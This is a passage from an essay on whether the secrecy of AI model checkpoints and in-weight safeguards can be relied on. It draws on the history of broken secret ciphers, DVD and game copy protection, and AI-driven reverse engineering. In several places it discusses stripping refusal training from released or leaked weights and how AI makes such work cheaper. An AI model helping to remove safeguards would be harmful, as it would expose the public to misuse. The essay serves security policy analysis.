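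For AI models, Swire's point applies to someone using a closed model that the developer monitors, while Aitel's applies to someone who has the weights and can make a million attempts in private. Withholding a checkpoint therefore raises an attacker's risk only until the attacker steals it. After that, the thief and anyone who receives a copy need no further contact with the developer.

### Systems that nobody can repair

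The case for openness relies heavily on the claim that it helps get flaws fixed. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue that hiding a flaw makes people less likely to fix it and criminals more likely to exploit it. Hackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge of a flaw can spread among them while most defenders remain unaware of it. Bellovin and Bush mention a weakness in the internet's system for looking up addresses, where secrecy probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection. They still favour giving manufacturers a short private warning, so that a tested fix is ready when the flaw becomes public.

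Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, took a less partisan view in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). In a simple model, after testers have spent time t on a large system, the remaining bugs turn up at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose that hiding the design makes bugs λ times harder for everybody to find. The testers' work is then worth only t/λ, so someone who could see the design would find bugs at a rate of λK/t. But attackers can't see it either, so they find bugs λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t. Under these idealised assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally and makes no difference overall. Anderson concluded that any advantage has to come from ways a real system departs from the model.

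The best objection from advocates of secrecy is that Anderson's balance holds only if defenders fix what they find. A company that finds a flaw in its software can send out a patch, which most users will eventually install, but a developer can't patch weights that people have already downloaded. If publishing a base model would help attackers immediately and give defenders nothing to fix, a principle drawn from repairable systems seems a poor reason to publish it.

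Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, offers a way to sort such cases. He asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four combinations:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open-source software: disclose | Information already in the public domain: disclosure matters little |
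| Helps attackers a lot | Sharing between agencies: weigh each case | Military operations: keep secret |

According to Swire's article, disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use a system, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing the enemy, and when no central authority can make them install a defence. Popular software often meets all three conditions, but a withheld checkpoint mostly doesn't. The developer can let chosen testers use it through its own service, as OpenAI did with early versions of GPT-4o, and can require its own staff to adopt better safeguards. If the checkpoint is also dangerous, it belongs in the table's military category. If it adds almost nothing to what people can already download, it is closer to the public domain category, and withholding it accomplishes little.

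Swire also thought that secrecy works best against a first attack and becomes less effective as attackers try again, learn and share what they find. A checkpoint is an extreme case because it may stay secret through many failed thefts, but one successful theft can end the secrecy permanently, since the thief can post the whole file.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish dangerous weights, but it also counts against relying on their secrecy. If a developer could repair the damage from a leak, it might reasonably accept a higher chance of one. Since it can't, a claim that depends on secrecy holds only if a leak remains very unlikely for as long as the checkpoint is dangerous, or if another protection is ready to take over.

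Hall and colleagues find several differences between AI and computer security that affect how far the older lessons carry over, although they discuss openness about AI systems in general and not the protection of weights. In ordinary software, the program is separate from the private data it handles, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so revealing the model can reveal some of the data too. Publishing the measures that a developer trains a model to satisfy may make those measures easier to game. Some people also fear that spreading AI widely could threaten humanity's survival, and Hall and colleagues know of no equivalent fear in computer security. They report a suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison, because flaws are hard to fix there as well. For example, the human immune system can't be quickly patched after someone publishes instructions for making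 a virus.

They still think security offers lessons, and one of their examples is the publication of anonymised records. In the 1990s and 2000s, organisations published medical, film-rental and other personal records after removing the names, believing that this made the people in them anonymous. Researchers then identified some of those people by combining the records with other information. This changed how organisations handled such data, but the published records could not be taken back. Organisations now seem less willing to publish records that would do harm if someone reversed the anonymising. A developer that applied the same lesson would worry less about how well its model refuses and more about what the model knows, because the knowledge remains after the refusals are removed.

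A developer can also be open about a safeguard without publishing the weights behind it. It can keep the base model private and still explain how it trained its model to refuse, which dangerous material it removed from the training text and how its tests went. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the method. But letting only selected people review a system is risky too. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe how a committee designing an early Wi-Fi security standard charged its members a substantial fee, which seems to have kept security researchers away. When those researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems.

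Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt another practice of security engineers, who write down which attacks a system is not designed to withstand. They want this record to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the developer has covered it. A developer that withholds a base model could state that its claims about misuse do not hold against someone who has that model's weights. This would not usefully help a thief, and it would tell hospitals, software maintainers and governments what to prepare for if the weights leaked.

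## What happened to ciphers whose designs were secret

Kerckhoffs and Shannon both expected the enemy to learn a cipher's design sooner or later. From the late 1980s, engineers nevertheless built secret ciphers into phones, smart cards and police radios that sold by the million. Cryptographers eventually got hold of several of these designs and published what they found, which provides some evidence of how well relying on secrecy worked.

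Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, and if the cipher is good, an attacker can do no better than try them all. If a shortcut finds the key in 2^40 steps, the cipher has only 40 bits of strength, regardless of its key length. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so losing 24 bits cuts the work by a factor of about 17 million.

### Mobile phones

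GSM, the digital phone standard of the 1990s, encrypts the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station. Its designers published most of the specifications around 1990 but kept the ciphers secret. European networks used A5/1, and many networks elsewhere used a weaker version, A5/2. The approximate design of A5/1 leaked in 1994. In 1999 a researcher reverse-engineered the exact design of both ciphers from an ordinary phone.

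Published attacks on A5/1 at first took between 2^40 and 2^45 steps, far fewer than its 64-bit key implied. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) then showed that a single PC could find the key to a conversation in real time. According to the paper, about 130 million Europeans relied on the cipher. In 2002 the industry added A5/3, a replacement with a published design, but networks could use it only with phones that supported it.

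The industry had also kept its cipher for mobile data secret. In 1998 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed that cipher, GEA-1, for GPRS, the service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. The cipher had to use a 64-bit key and be generally exportable under the restrictions of the time. ETSI's evaluation team decided that GEA-1 was exportable and gave adequate protection against eavesdropping.

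Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) found in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that GEA-1, a mobile data cipher whose design was secret, had only 40 bits of strength. GEA-1 uses the key to fill three small blocks of memory called registers. Two of these hold 64 bits between them, so they should be able to start in nearly 2^64 different states, but the way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2^40. To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers tried a million random variants of the two registers, and none lost nearly as many possible states. They concluded that the designers had probably weakened the cipher on purpose to satisfy export rules. They don't know which rules applied, but a French decree of 1998 relaxed the controls on using and importing ciphers that an attacker could break in 2^40 trials.

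In 2011, two researchers reverse engineered GEA-1 and broke it live on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the full design. A decade later, an anonymous source gave the design to Beierle and colleagues. ETSI had prohibited GEA-1 in phones in 2013, but all six models from 2016 to 2018 that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported it. In a survey of 100 operators, none still gave GEA-1 priority. A phone that supports GEA-1 is vulnerable anyway, because a fake base station can make it switch to GEA-1 and so expose an earlier session that used a stronger cipher.

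The phone industry added a check for GEA-1 to its certification tests in January 2021. The successor, GEA-2, showed no sign of deliberate weakening but also provided less than 64-bit security, and ETSI decided that future phones should drop it too, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

### Travel cards, and a court case about publishing

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP, formerly part of Philips. People used it to open office doors and to pay for journeys on Dutch public transport and the London Underground, and NXP had sold about a billion cards by March 2008, according to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). The company had kept the card's cipher, Crypto-1, secret since the mid-1990s. Crypto-1's key was 48 bits long, which would have been short even for a cipher with no other weaknesses.

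Two German researchers, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, were the first to point out weaknesses in the MIFARE Classic card. *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (De Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008) described an inexpensive way to read secret information from the card's memory by exploiting its poor random numbers. A larger group at the same university then reverse engineered the cipher and the rest of the card's security. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reported an attack that found a secret key in under a second on ordinary hardware.

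The university had privately warned the Dutch government and NXP in March. NXP went to court to stop publication of the full article, arguing that it would help people break into secured systems and travel without paying (EDRi, *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*). On 18 July 2008 the court refused, holding that freedom of speech outweighed NXP's commercial interests and that scientific publication carries great weight in a democratic society (SecureIDNews, *Dutch court denies NXP injunction*, 2008). The court considered that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article (The Next Web, *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands*, 2008).

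The article was due at a conference in October, so NXP and its customers had about seven months from the first warning. That was a short time to replace a cipher built into the hardware of a billion cards. A transport company could watch for cloned cards in the meantime, but it had to issue new cards to remove the weakness.

### Police radios

TETRA is a radio system for police, emergency services and armed forces in more than 100 countries. Railways, pipelines and electricity grids use it too. ETSI standardised it in 1995 with secret ciphers, which manufacturers could see only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement and protected their radios against reverse engineering.

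Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue nevertheless recovered three of the ciphers from a common Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports that TEA1, the version for general commercial use, takes an 80-bit key and compresses it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a consumer graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. At the same speed, a search of all the 80-bit keys would take more than 400 million years. The attacker only has to listen to the radio traffic, and the method also works on old recordings.

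Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, the version for European emergency services, but they found four other vulnerabilities in the system, including a critical one that affects every TETRA cipher. Someone could have discovered the critical one from the public parts of the standard, and the researchers suspect that secrecy around the rest discouraged people from looking.

Replacing TEA1 is expensive because every radio in a network needs a software update or has to be replaced, and the network can't run both ciphers securely during the changeover. Meijer and colleagues expected this to be infeasible for many users. Only emergency services could use TEA2, the obvious substitute. When the journalist Kim Zetter raised this restriction with Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, he answered that export controls had shaped all the ciphers and that some states could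 get TEA3 instead (Zetter, *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*).

ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" for TEA1, again citing export rules, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. The best reply, from Alich, Askeland and colleagues' *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, is that a cipher with an openly stated 32-bit key would have met the same rules without disguising its strength.

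ETSI had also been planning to keep its next set of TETRA ciphers secret. In October 2023, two months after the disclosure, its committee agreed by consensus to publish all the ciphers that protect the radio link, and ETSI (2023) invited academics to review them. In *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms*, a spokesperson told Land Mobile that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s. ETSI published the newer ciphers in July 2024 in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specification*.

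Alich and colleagues, outside cryptographers who accepted the invitation, found that one of TEA3's registers starts repeating itself after roughly 2^40 steps, whereas a better design could have reached 2^80. This would allow an attack on about three quarters of the keys if another input to the cipher were 32 bits long, but that input is only 29 bits long, and they could not turn the flaw into a practical attack. They also point out that TEA7, which ETSI introduced in 2022, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits.

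Midnight Blue returned to TETRA in 2025. Two years earlier, it had suggested end-to-end encryption, an optional extra layer between the two radios, as a defence against the flaws it had found, but warned that it could not vouch for products it had been unable to inspect. When it later inspected one, it found that a variant of this extra layer cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits (Critical Comms, *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*). An attacker could also insert fake speech into an encrypted call without knowing the key. The Hacker News (2025) also reported that the fix for one of the original critical flaws was insufficient.

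| Cipher | Years secret | How the secrecy ended | Stated key | Actual strength | What replacement took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 (phone calls) | About 1990 to 1999 | Partial leak in 1994, then reverse engineering | 64 bits | A PC finds the key in real time | A new cipher in 2002, with phones and networks that support it |
| Crypto-1 (travel and access cards) | Mid-1990s to 2008 | Reverse engineering | 48 bits | Under a second on ordinary hardware | New cards, with about a billion already sold |
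| GEA-1 (mobile data) | 1998 to 2021 | Partial reverse engineering in 2011, then an anonymous source | 64 bits | 40 bits | A ban in 2013 that phone makers ignored for years |
| TEA1 (radios) | 1995 to 2023 | Reverse engineering | 80 bits | 32 bits | An update or replacement for every radio in a network |

### Why the hidden designs were also weak

Secrecy kept the designs from the people most likely to notice a weakness and tell users about it. Academics have little reason to sign ETSI's agreement because it bars them from publishing, but it doesn't bind a spy who steals the document. Meijer and colleagues argue that the restrictions probably hindered scientists more than attackers. Once independent cryptographers had the full designs, they found weaknesses quickly. The real-time attack on A5/1 came about a year after the exact design became public, and the weakness in TEA1 is obvious to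 any specialist who reads the description.

Some people may have known about the weakness in TEA1 for much longer. After Midnight Blue had extracted the TETRA ciphers, it learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. Those researchers had noticed the same weakness and did not intend to publish it. If a university group could get the design this way, an intelligence service probably could too.

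Two of the ciphers in the table, GEA-1 and TEA1, seem to have been weak because of export rules rather than secrecy, and their designers presumably knew they were weak. An open cipher with 32 bits of strength would have been just as easy to break. In these two cases, secrecy did harm mostly by misleading customers. A power company that believed its cipher had 80 bits of strength had no reason to add its own encryption in the 1990s, as it could have done if it had known the real figure was 32.

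Defenders of the secrecy can point out that TEA1 was in service for 28 years before anybody publicly broke it. A published version would have been broken at once. Secrecy very likely kept out amateurs and ordinary criminals. But someone who records radio traffic and decrypts it at home leaves no trace, so we can infer little from the lack of known attacks about the attackers with the most skill and the best access.

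### Secret designs that did better

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Skipjack, a cipher with an 80-bit key, for the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them with a warrant. The NSA classified Skipjack's design when it introduced the chip in 1993, but the government let a few outside experts study it in confidence. Part of their report resurfaced in an anonymous mailing-list post (1998). The experts assumed that an attacker knew the design, found no shortcut for breaking the cipher, and concluded that its strength didn't depend on secrecy. They supported keeping the design classified for other reasons, such as protecting techniques the NSA used elsewhere.

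The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and cryptographers began testing the reviewers' conclusion that it was secure the same day. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes an attack, found after several hours of work, that breaks a 16-round version faster than trying every key. The researchers suspected that the design had no large margin of safety. Within a year, cryptographers had extended the attacks to 31 rounds. One group also found that it could break a 32-round version in under a million steps if it removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a basic way of combining bits. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, so the reviewers appear to have been right, but the margin of safety was small.

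Ron Rivest designed RC4 in 1987 for the company RSA Data Security, which treated it as a trade secret until someone anonymously posted the code to a mailing list in 1994. The leak didn't break the cipher, which was fast and simple, and browsers and websites kept using it for about two decades. Cryptographers gradually found patterns in its output that should not have been there, and the early Wi-Fi standard used it so badly that attackers could recover the network's key. In 2015 the internet's main standards body prohibited it for secure web connections. RC4's security had never depended much on the trade secret, so the company lost more from the leak than its users did. Its long decline also shows that people can keep using a weak cipher for years after its design becomes public.

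TEA2 belongs with these two. Midnight Blue published its design alongside that of TEA1, another ETSI cipher. TEA1 failed the test of publication, but TEA2 passed, and European police forces did not have to abandon it. ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* says its stronger ciphers should remain just as secure if they don't stay secret.

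### Why the record is skewed

Most of what the public knows about secret ciphers comes from papers describing how they were broken. A cryptographer who extracts a design and finds no flaws has much less to publish, and outsiders can't write about a design that stayed secret. The published cases therefore probably make secret ciphers look worse than they were.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 30 of 100 secret ciphers are weak, and researchers obtain 20 of the 100 at random. They would expect to get 6 weak ciphers and 14 sound ones. If they publish papers on all 6 weak ones but only 2 of the sound ones, three quarters of the ciphers in the literature will be weak, compared with 30% of all the secret ciphers.

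Failures can also go unreported. The Bochum group didn't plan to publish what it knew about TEA1, and intelligence agencies that break a cipher have good reason to keep it secret. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments encryption machines that American and German intelligence had secretly arranged to weaken. Nobody knows whether unreported successes outnumber unreported failures.

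ETSI's decision to publish covered all seven TETRA ciphers, whether or not anyone had broken them, so they are a slightly fairer sample. Three of them (TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7) are much weaker than their stated key lengths imply. The other four have no known practical break, although cryptographers have barely begun to examine them. Seven related ciphers from one export-controlled product line can't establish a general failure rate, but they do suggest that secret designs aren't always weak and that it isn't safe to trust them without examination.

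### A weakness found in the open

HAWK is a recent example of a design that was public from the start. It is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was built to resist future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a much better attack on HAWK. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

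HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their proposal the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The attack roughly halves the block size, which determines how hard it is to work out the secret key. That difficulty grows exponentially with the block size, so a scheme meant to provide 128 bits of strength would provide about 64. No production system was using HAWK, so nobody had to replace any hardware.

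Publication contributed to this good outcome, but so did the standards process, which allowed time for review before anyone depended on the design. Expert reviewers had missed the attack for two years, and if NIST had approved HAWK sooner, replacing it could have been as difficult as replacing TEA1.

AI also weakens one argument for openness. A company that wanted many skilled people to look for flaws in its secret cipher used to need outside academics, but it could now pay for AI to do much of that work privately. This would help an owner who wants to find flaws, but it wouldn't help customers if the owner already knows of a flaw and chooses not to disclose it.

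### What carries over to checkpoints

Once radio users learned of the flaw that secrecy had hidden in TEA1, they could add another layer of encryption or press ETSI for a better cipher. Publishing a pre-alignment checkpoint would give defenders little to repair, because the secrecy hides a capability rather than a flaw. The Dutch court's reasoning doesn't support publishing a checkpoint either. The court protected an article about a defect in a product, whereas a checkpoint's weights are what someone intending misuse would want.

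The record of secret ciphers is more relevant to the safeguards around a model. Refusal training, data filtering and hardening against retraining are designs that may have flaws their developers haven't noticed or would rather not discuss. If a developer says that unlocking its model would cost $5 million, and only its own staff have tested this, the public has to rely on the developer's word, much as a power company that bought 80-bit radios had to rely on the seller's. Outside review would help, and it doesn't require publishing the weights.

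The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers are allowed to say. The outside experts who reviewed Skipjack assumed that the enemy had the design, and they published a conclusion that people could later check. ETSI's evaluators judged GEA-1 adequate for its intended use, under requirements that included exportability, and customers never learned that the cipher had only 40 bits of strength. A developer that invites reviewers to study its safeguards should therefore let them report a comparable measure of strength, such as how much it would cost to get dangerous help from the model if its checkpoint leaked.

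The dates in the table are a poor guide to how long a checkpoint will stay secret, because all four ciphers, like the later DVD and Blu-ray systems, were inside products that anyone could buy. The leaks are more relevant, because a checkpoint also has people who can copy it. Anonymous sources leaked the outline of A5/1, the code of RC4 and the full design of GEA-1.

Users of a broken cipher can move to a better one, even if it takes years. But a leaked checkpoint may endanger people who have never used the developer's products, and switching to another model wouldn't protect them from someone else running the leaked one.

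## What happened to copy protection that ships its secret to the user

Digital rights management (DRM) restricts what people can do with the films, music and games they have bought. It uses ciphers, as phones and police radios do, but a film studio sells discs to people it doesn't trust, so the receiver and the enemy in Shannon's theory may be the same person.

Better cryptography can't remove this problem. Customers must be able to watch the film, so the disc and player they own must together contain everything needed to unlock it. The manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or scatter it through a program, but can't leave it out. This leaves manufacturers few alternatives to security by obscurity. Hall and colleagues mention DRM as a field where it is still common.

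### DVDs, Blu-ray and the cable to the television

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with a secret cipher called the Content Scramble System (CSS), which used keys of only 40 bits. Each player manufacturer had its own key, and the industry could in principle cut off a careless manufacturer by making future discs that its key couldn't unlock. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS, which unlocked DVDs, appeared online. Cryptographers then found the exposed cipher so weak that people could unlock discs without any manufacturer's key, so cutting off a manufacturer would not have stopped copying. Replacing CSS would have left existing players unable to play new films, and the industry kept using CSS.

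The industry planned for leaks when it designed the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), for Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD. AACS has a published design and uses 128-bit keys. Each player holds its own set of keys, and each disc carries a block of data that an approved player uses with its keys to unlock that disc. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body can revoke them by changing the block on future discs so that it no longer works for that player.

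AACS revokes players by arranging them all in a branching tree and giving each disc one entry for each large group that contains no revoked players. With r revoked players, a disc needs at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players exist. Revoking three players out of a billion takes at most five entries, whereas the obvious method, a separate entry for each approved player, would take almost a billion.

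The first HD DVD players reached shops in 2006. That December, a pseudonymous programmer announced that he could unlock the discs, and by February 2007 people were sharing a single key that worked on those released so far. The licensing body sent legal letters to websites that printed the key. On 1 May, users of the news site Digg posted it so many times that the site gave up deleting it. The licensing body revoked the keys of the software player involved, whose users had to install an update to watch new films. But about a week before the first discs with a replacement key went on sale, someone had reportedly found that key too.

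Revocation let the industry protect new discs after each leak, which it had never managed with CSS, but it did nothing for films already sold. A disc from 2006 has its block of data pressed into the plastic, so the key from February 2007 will always unlock it.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel designed, encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a television. It also lets each device check that the other is licensed, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. A licensing authority generates the keys for every device from one master key, which it doesn't give to manufacturers. In 2001, cryptographers warned that anyone with the keys from enough devices could calculate the master key.

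In September 2010, someone anonymously posted the HDCP master key online. Intel confirmed that it was genuine and could produce valid keys for new devices, according to CBS News' *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*. Revoking individual devices became pointless, because anyone with the master key could make another device key. The leak effectively killed the first version of HDCP, according to *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), although most televisions were probably still using it two years later. The second version uses standard encryption.

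Intel expected HDCP to remain useful. According to TechSpot, it said that several hundred licensed companies would keep using the system and that it had legal remedies against any device that exploited the leak. Copying also took more work than with DeCSS. A reader commenting on *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, a 2010 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, pointed out that copiers would still need something to plug the cable into. Threatening lawsuits makes sense against a company that sells gadgets in shops, but it would do much less to stop an anonymous person who has a stolen AI model and plans to hurt people.

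### Why one break serves everybody

DRM is much weaker because people who want a free copy don't each have to break it themselves. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, explains why. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files, from copying CDs to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will always be able to get a widely distributed file in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, once one expert unlocks a film, everyone else only has to find a copy.

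The number of customers makes such an expert very hard to avoid. If each of N people independently has a small chance p of breaking the protection and sharing the result, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^N

If only one customer in 100,000 has the skill and inclination to break copy protection, the chance that none of a million customers breaks it is about 1 in 22,000.

The Microsoft researchers called a system weak if breaking one player also breaks the others ("break once, break everywhere"), and CSS was their main example. People spread the DeCSS code through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Giving each player different keys helps but isn't enough, because someone who breaks a single player can still share every film it plays.

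Biddle and colleagues thought that how well DRM works depends on how easily copies spread. If people can share only within small, isolated groups of friends, even weak protection is highly effective, but if copies reach everybody instantly, even sophisticated protection fails. In 2002 most people had 56-kilobit-per-second modems, so downloading a 4.7-gigabyte DVD would have taken almost eight days. At 100 megabits per second, the larger gpt-oss model takes about an hour and a half to download. Running a very large model is still harder than playing a film because few people own suitable hardware, but others can rent it.

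They also noticed that people broke the protection on DVDs very soon after it became practical to share video. Earlier DRM had often lasted for months or years, but the material it protected was of little interest and also available unprotected. When protection goes unbroken for a long time, it may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to break it. The same applies to an AI safeguard that has survived on a weak model, because anyone wanting dangerous help would look elsewhere.

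"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised sellers to compete with free copies on price and convenience. The film industry could do this, and DVDs sold far better than it had expected even though CSS, their copy protection, failed. But offering a more convenient service won't help an AI developer win back someone who is using a leaked model to plan an attack.

### What twelve weeks of protection are worth

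A game publisher makes much of its money soon after release, so it may not need protection to last. Denuvo, which Irdeto sells to PC game publishers, is the best-studied example. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that crackers needed about a month to defeat it in 2014. A 2016 version held for about a year and a half, but in 2017 crackers were again releasing unlocked games on launch day. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were actively cracking it, and most games stayed locked.

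William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated in 2024 how much money this protection saves. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He didn't have the publishers' accounts, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. He then compared cracked games with similar uncracked ones.

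WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates of the loss:

| When crackers unlock the game | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

A simple model can explain the decline. Suppose a crack costs the publisher a fixed share, d, of whatever the game has still to earn, and let R(t) be the fraction of its revenue that comes after week t. Then

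loss = d × R(t)

At release all the revenue is still to come, so R is 1 and d is about 20%. A loss of 5% after six weeks would mean that only a quarter of the revenue was still to come, and by week twelve almost none would be.

This evidence is observational, but good for a question of this kind. Crackers choose which games to attack, so if they cracked the most popular ones first, Volckmann could have confused the effect of a crack with the effect of popularity. That is less likely because he found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. heise also gives a lower average loss of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. The sample includes games that nobody cracked, so it is less prone to the selection effect that distorts the record of secret ciphers. But every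 game had Denuvo at launch, so the comparison can't show how many sales publishers lost because some customers dislike DRM.

Volckmann saw "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months (Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*). Some publishers remove it later.

Publishers can no longer count on even twelve weeks of protection. In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new way around Denuvo, and in 2026 pirates released *Resident Evil Requiem* within about an hour of its launch. The method requires players to disable much of the security in Windows, which may deter some of them. Denuvo has promised stronger protection and has sued a hacker over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

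### A safety claim that holds for twelve weeks

For a dangerous AI model, R(t) would be the fraction of the possible harm that is still to come after week t. A game's R(t) falls quickly because most fans buy it early, but a model's capacity for harm doesn't fall in a similar way after launch. Suppose an unlocked model would be dangerous at a constant rate for ten years, or about 520 weeks. A safeguard that fails after twelve weeks would then prevent only about 2% of the harm.

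The danger could grow after launch, as the hardware to run the model gets cheaper and more people learn how to modify it. Better public models would eventually make this one matter less, but the public would be no safer if those models could give the same help.

Twelve weeks can still be valuable if somebody uses them to reduce the harm that remains, as in the earlier example of a developer that withholds a model while software makers fix flaws in their products. Stockpiling a vaccine or changing how laboratories screen orders for DNA would probably take much longer. A developer that wants credit for temporary protection should therefore state what will reduce the danger and by when. If that work is late, the developer should stop making the claim or extend the protection.

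Publishers can also tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in a safety claim. If crackers unlock one game in its first week, a company with several games can cover the loss with profits from the others, so it can sensibly judge its copy protection by the average loss. If one leaked model helps somebody cause an epidemic, the developer can't make up for it with the models that didn't leak.

### When skilled work becomes cheap

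Denuvo succeeded in its best years partly because few people were both able and willing to break it. AI is making related skills much less scarce. People usually buy software as machine code, which is hard to read. Decompiling it means reconstructing source code that a programmer can understand and change. In "matching" decompilation, the reconstructed source must compile to a byte-for-byte copy of the original file.

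On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website for people who reverse-engineer video games, announced that it was closing. Its administrator explained that AI had "broken" the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). A moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years, but recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do much of the work with some human guidance. One developer used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game until 83% of its functions matched the original exactly (Tom's Hardware, *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*). On a benchmark of similar problems, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*).

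AI wasn't the only reason for the sudden progress. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games and that their tools had improved. Matching decompilation also suits AI agents unusually well, because a program can compare the two files and immediately show whether the agent has succeeded. Rebuilding an old game is a different task from defeating current copy protection, and Tom's Hardware attributes the 2026 failures of Denuvo to MKDev's research without mentioning AI.

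Still, a protection that would take an expert two years to defeat gets weaker as expert work gets cheaper, even if nobody discovers a new flaw. Cheaper work has much less effect on a cipher that can be broken only by trying every key. If the same money bought a thousand times as many guesses, a 128-bit key would lose only about 10 bits of practical strength. AI can also find mathematical shortcuts, as it did with HAWK, but that requires discovering something new about the cipher.

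AI probably helps more with attacks on a model's safeguards when it can easily check the results. A program can tell fairly reliably whether a modified model still refuses requests. Checking whether the model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work is much harder and may require a laboratory. Cheap AI labour should therefore weaken safeguards that hide knowledge the model already has sooner than safeguards that keep it from having that knowledge. A developer that estimates it would cost $5 million to unlock its model should date the estimate, state how much AI assistance it assumed, and repeat the test when better AI becomes available.

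### Which secrets a model ships to its users

An open-weight model with its safeguards inside the weights has the same basic problem as a DVD. In arrangements B and C, the developer gives users weights that contain both the model's abilities and the safeguards meant to restrict those abilities, and users must be able to run the whole model. Every download is identical, so once one person removes the refusals and posts the result, nobody else has to repeat the work.

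Biddle and colleagues distinguished protecting a film, which requires hiding a secret, from tying a program to one computer, which only requires stopping people from altering the program. They considered the second problem easier, though attackers had already broken all the software copy protection in use at the time. Refusal training resembles the second problem, because a released model contains no hidden key and the developer needs the refusals to survive when users alter the weights.

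AI developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model while keeping almost everything that ordinary users want. Film studios have no equivalent option, because the disc has to contain the film.

The Microsoft researchers' argument doesn't cover a checkpoint in the developer's vault, at least until it leaks. It was about files that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and the researchers expressly set aside military, industrial and personal secrets. If 50 employees can copy a checkpoint and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, like the customers in the earlier example, there is a 99.95% chance that none of them will. This leaves out hackers and spies, who might try much harder to get a checkpoint than a film. But the calculation shows why a long series of broken DRM systems isn't good evidence that a vault will fail.

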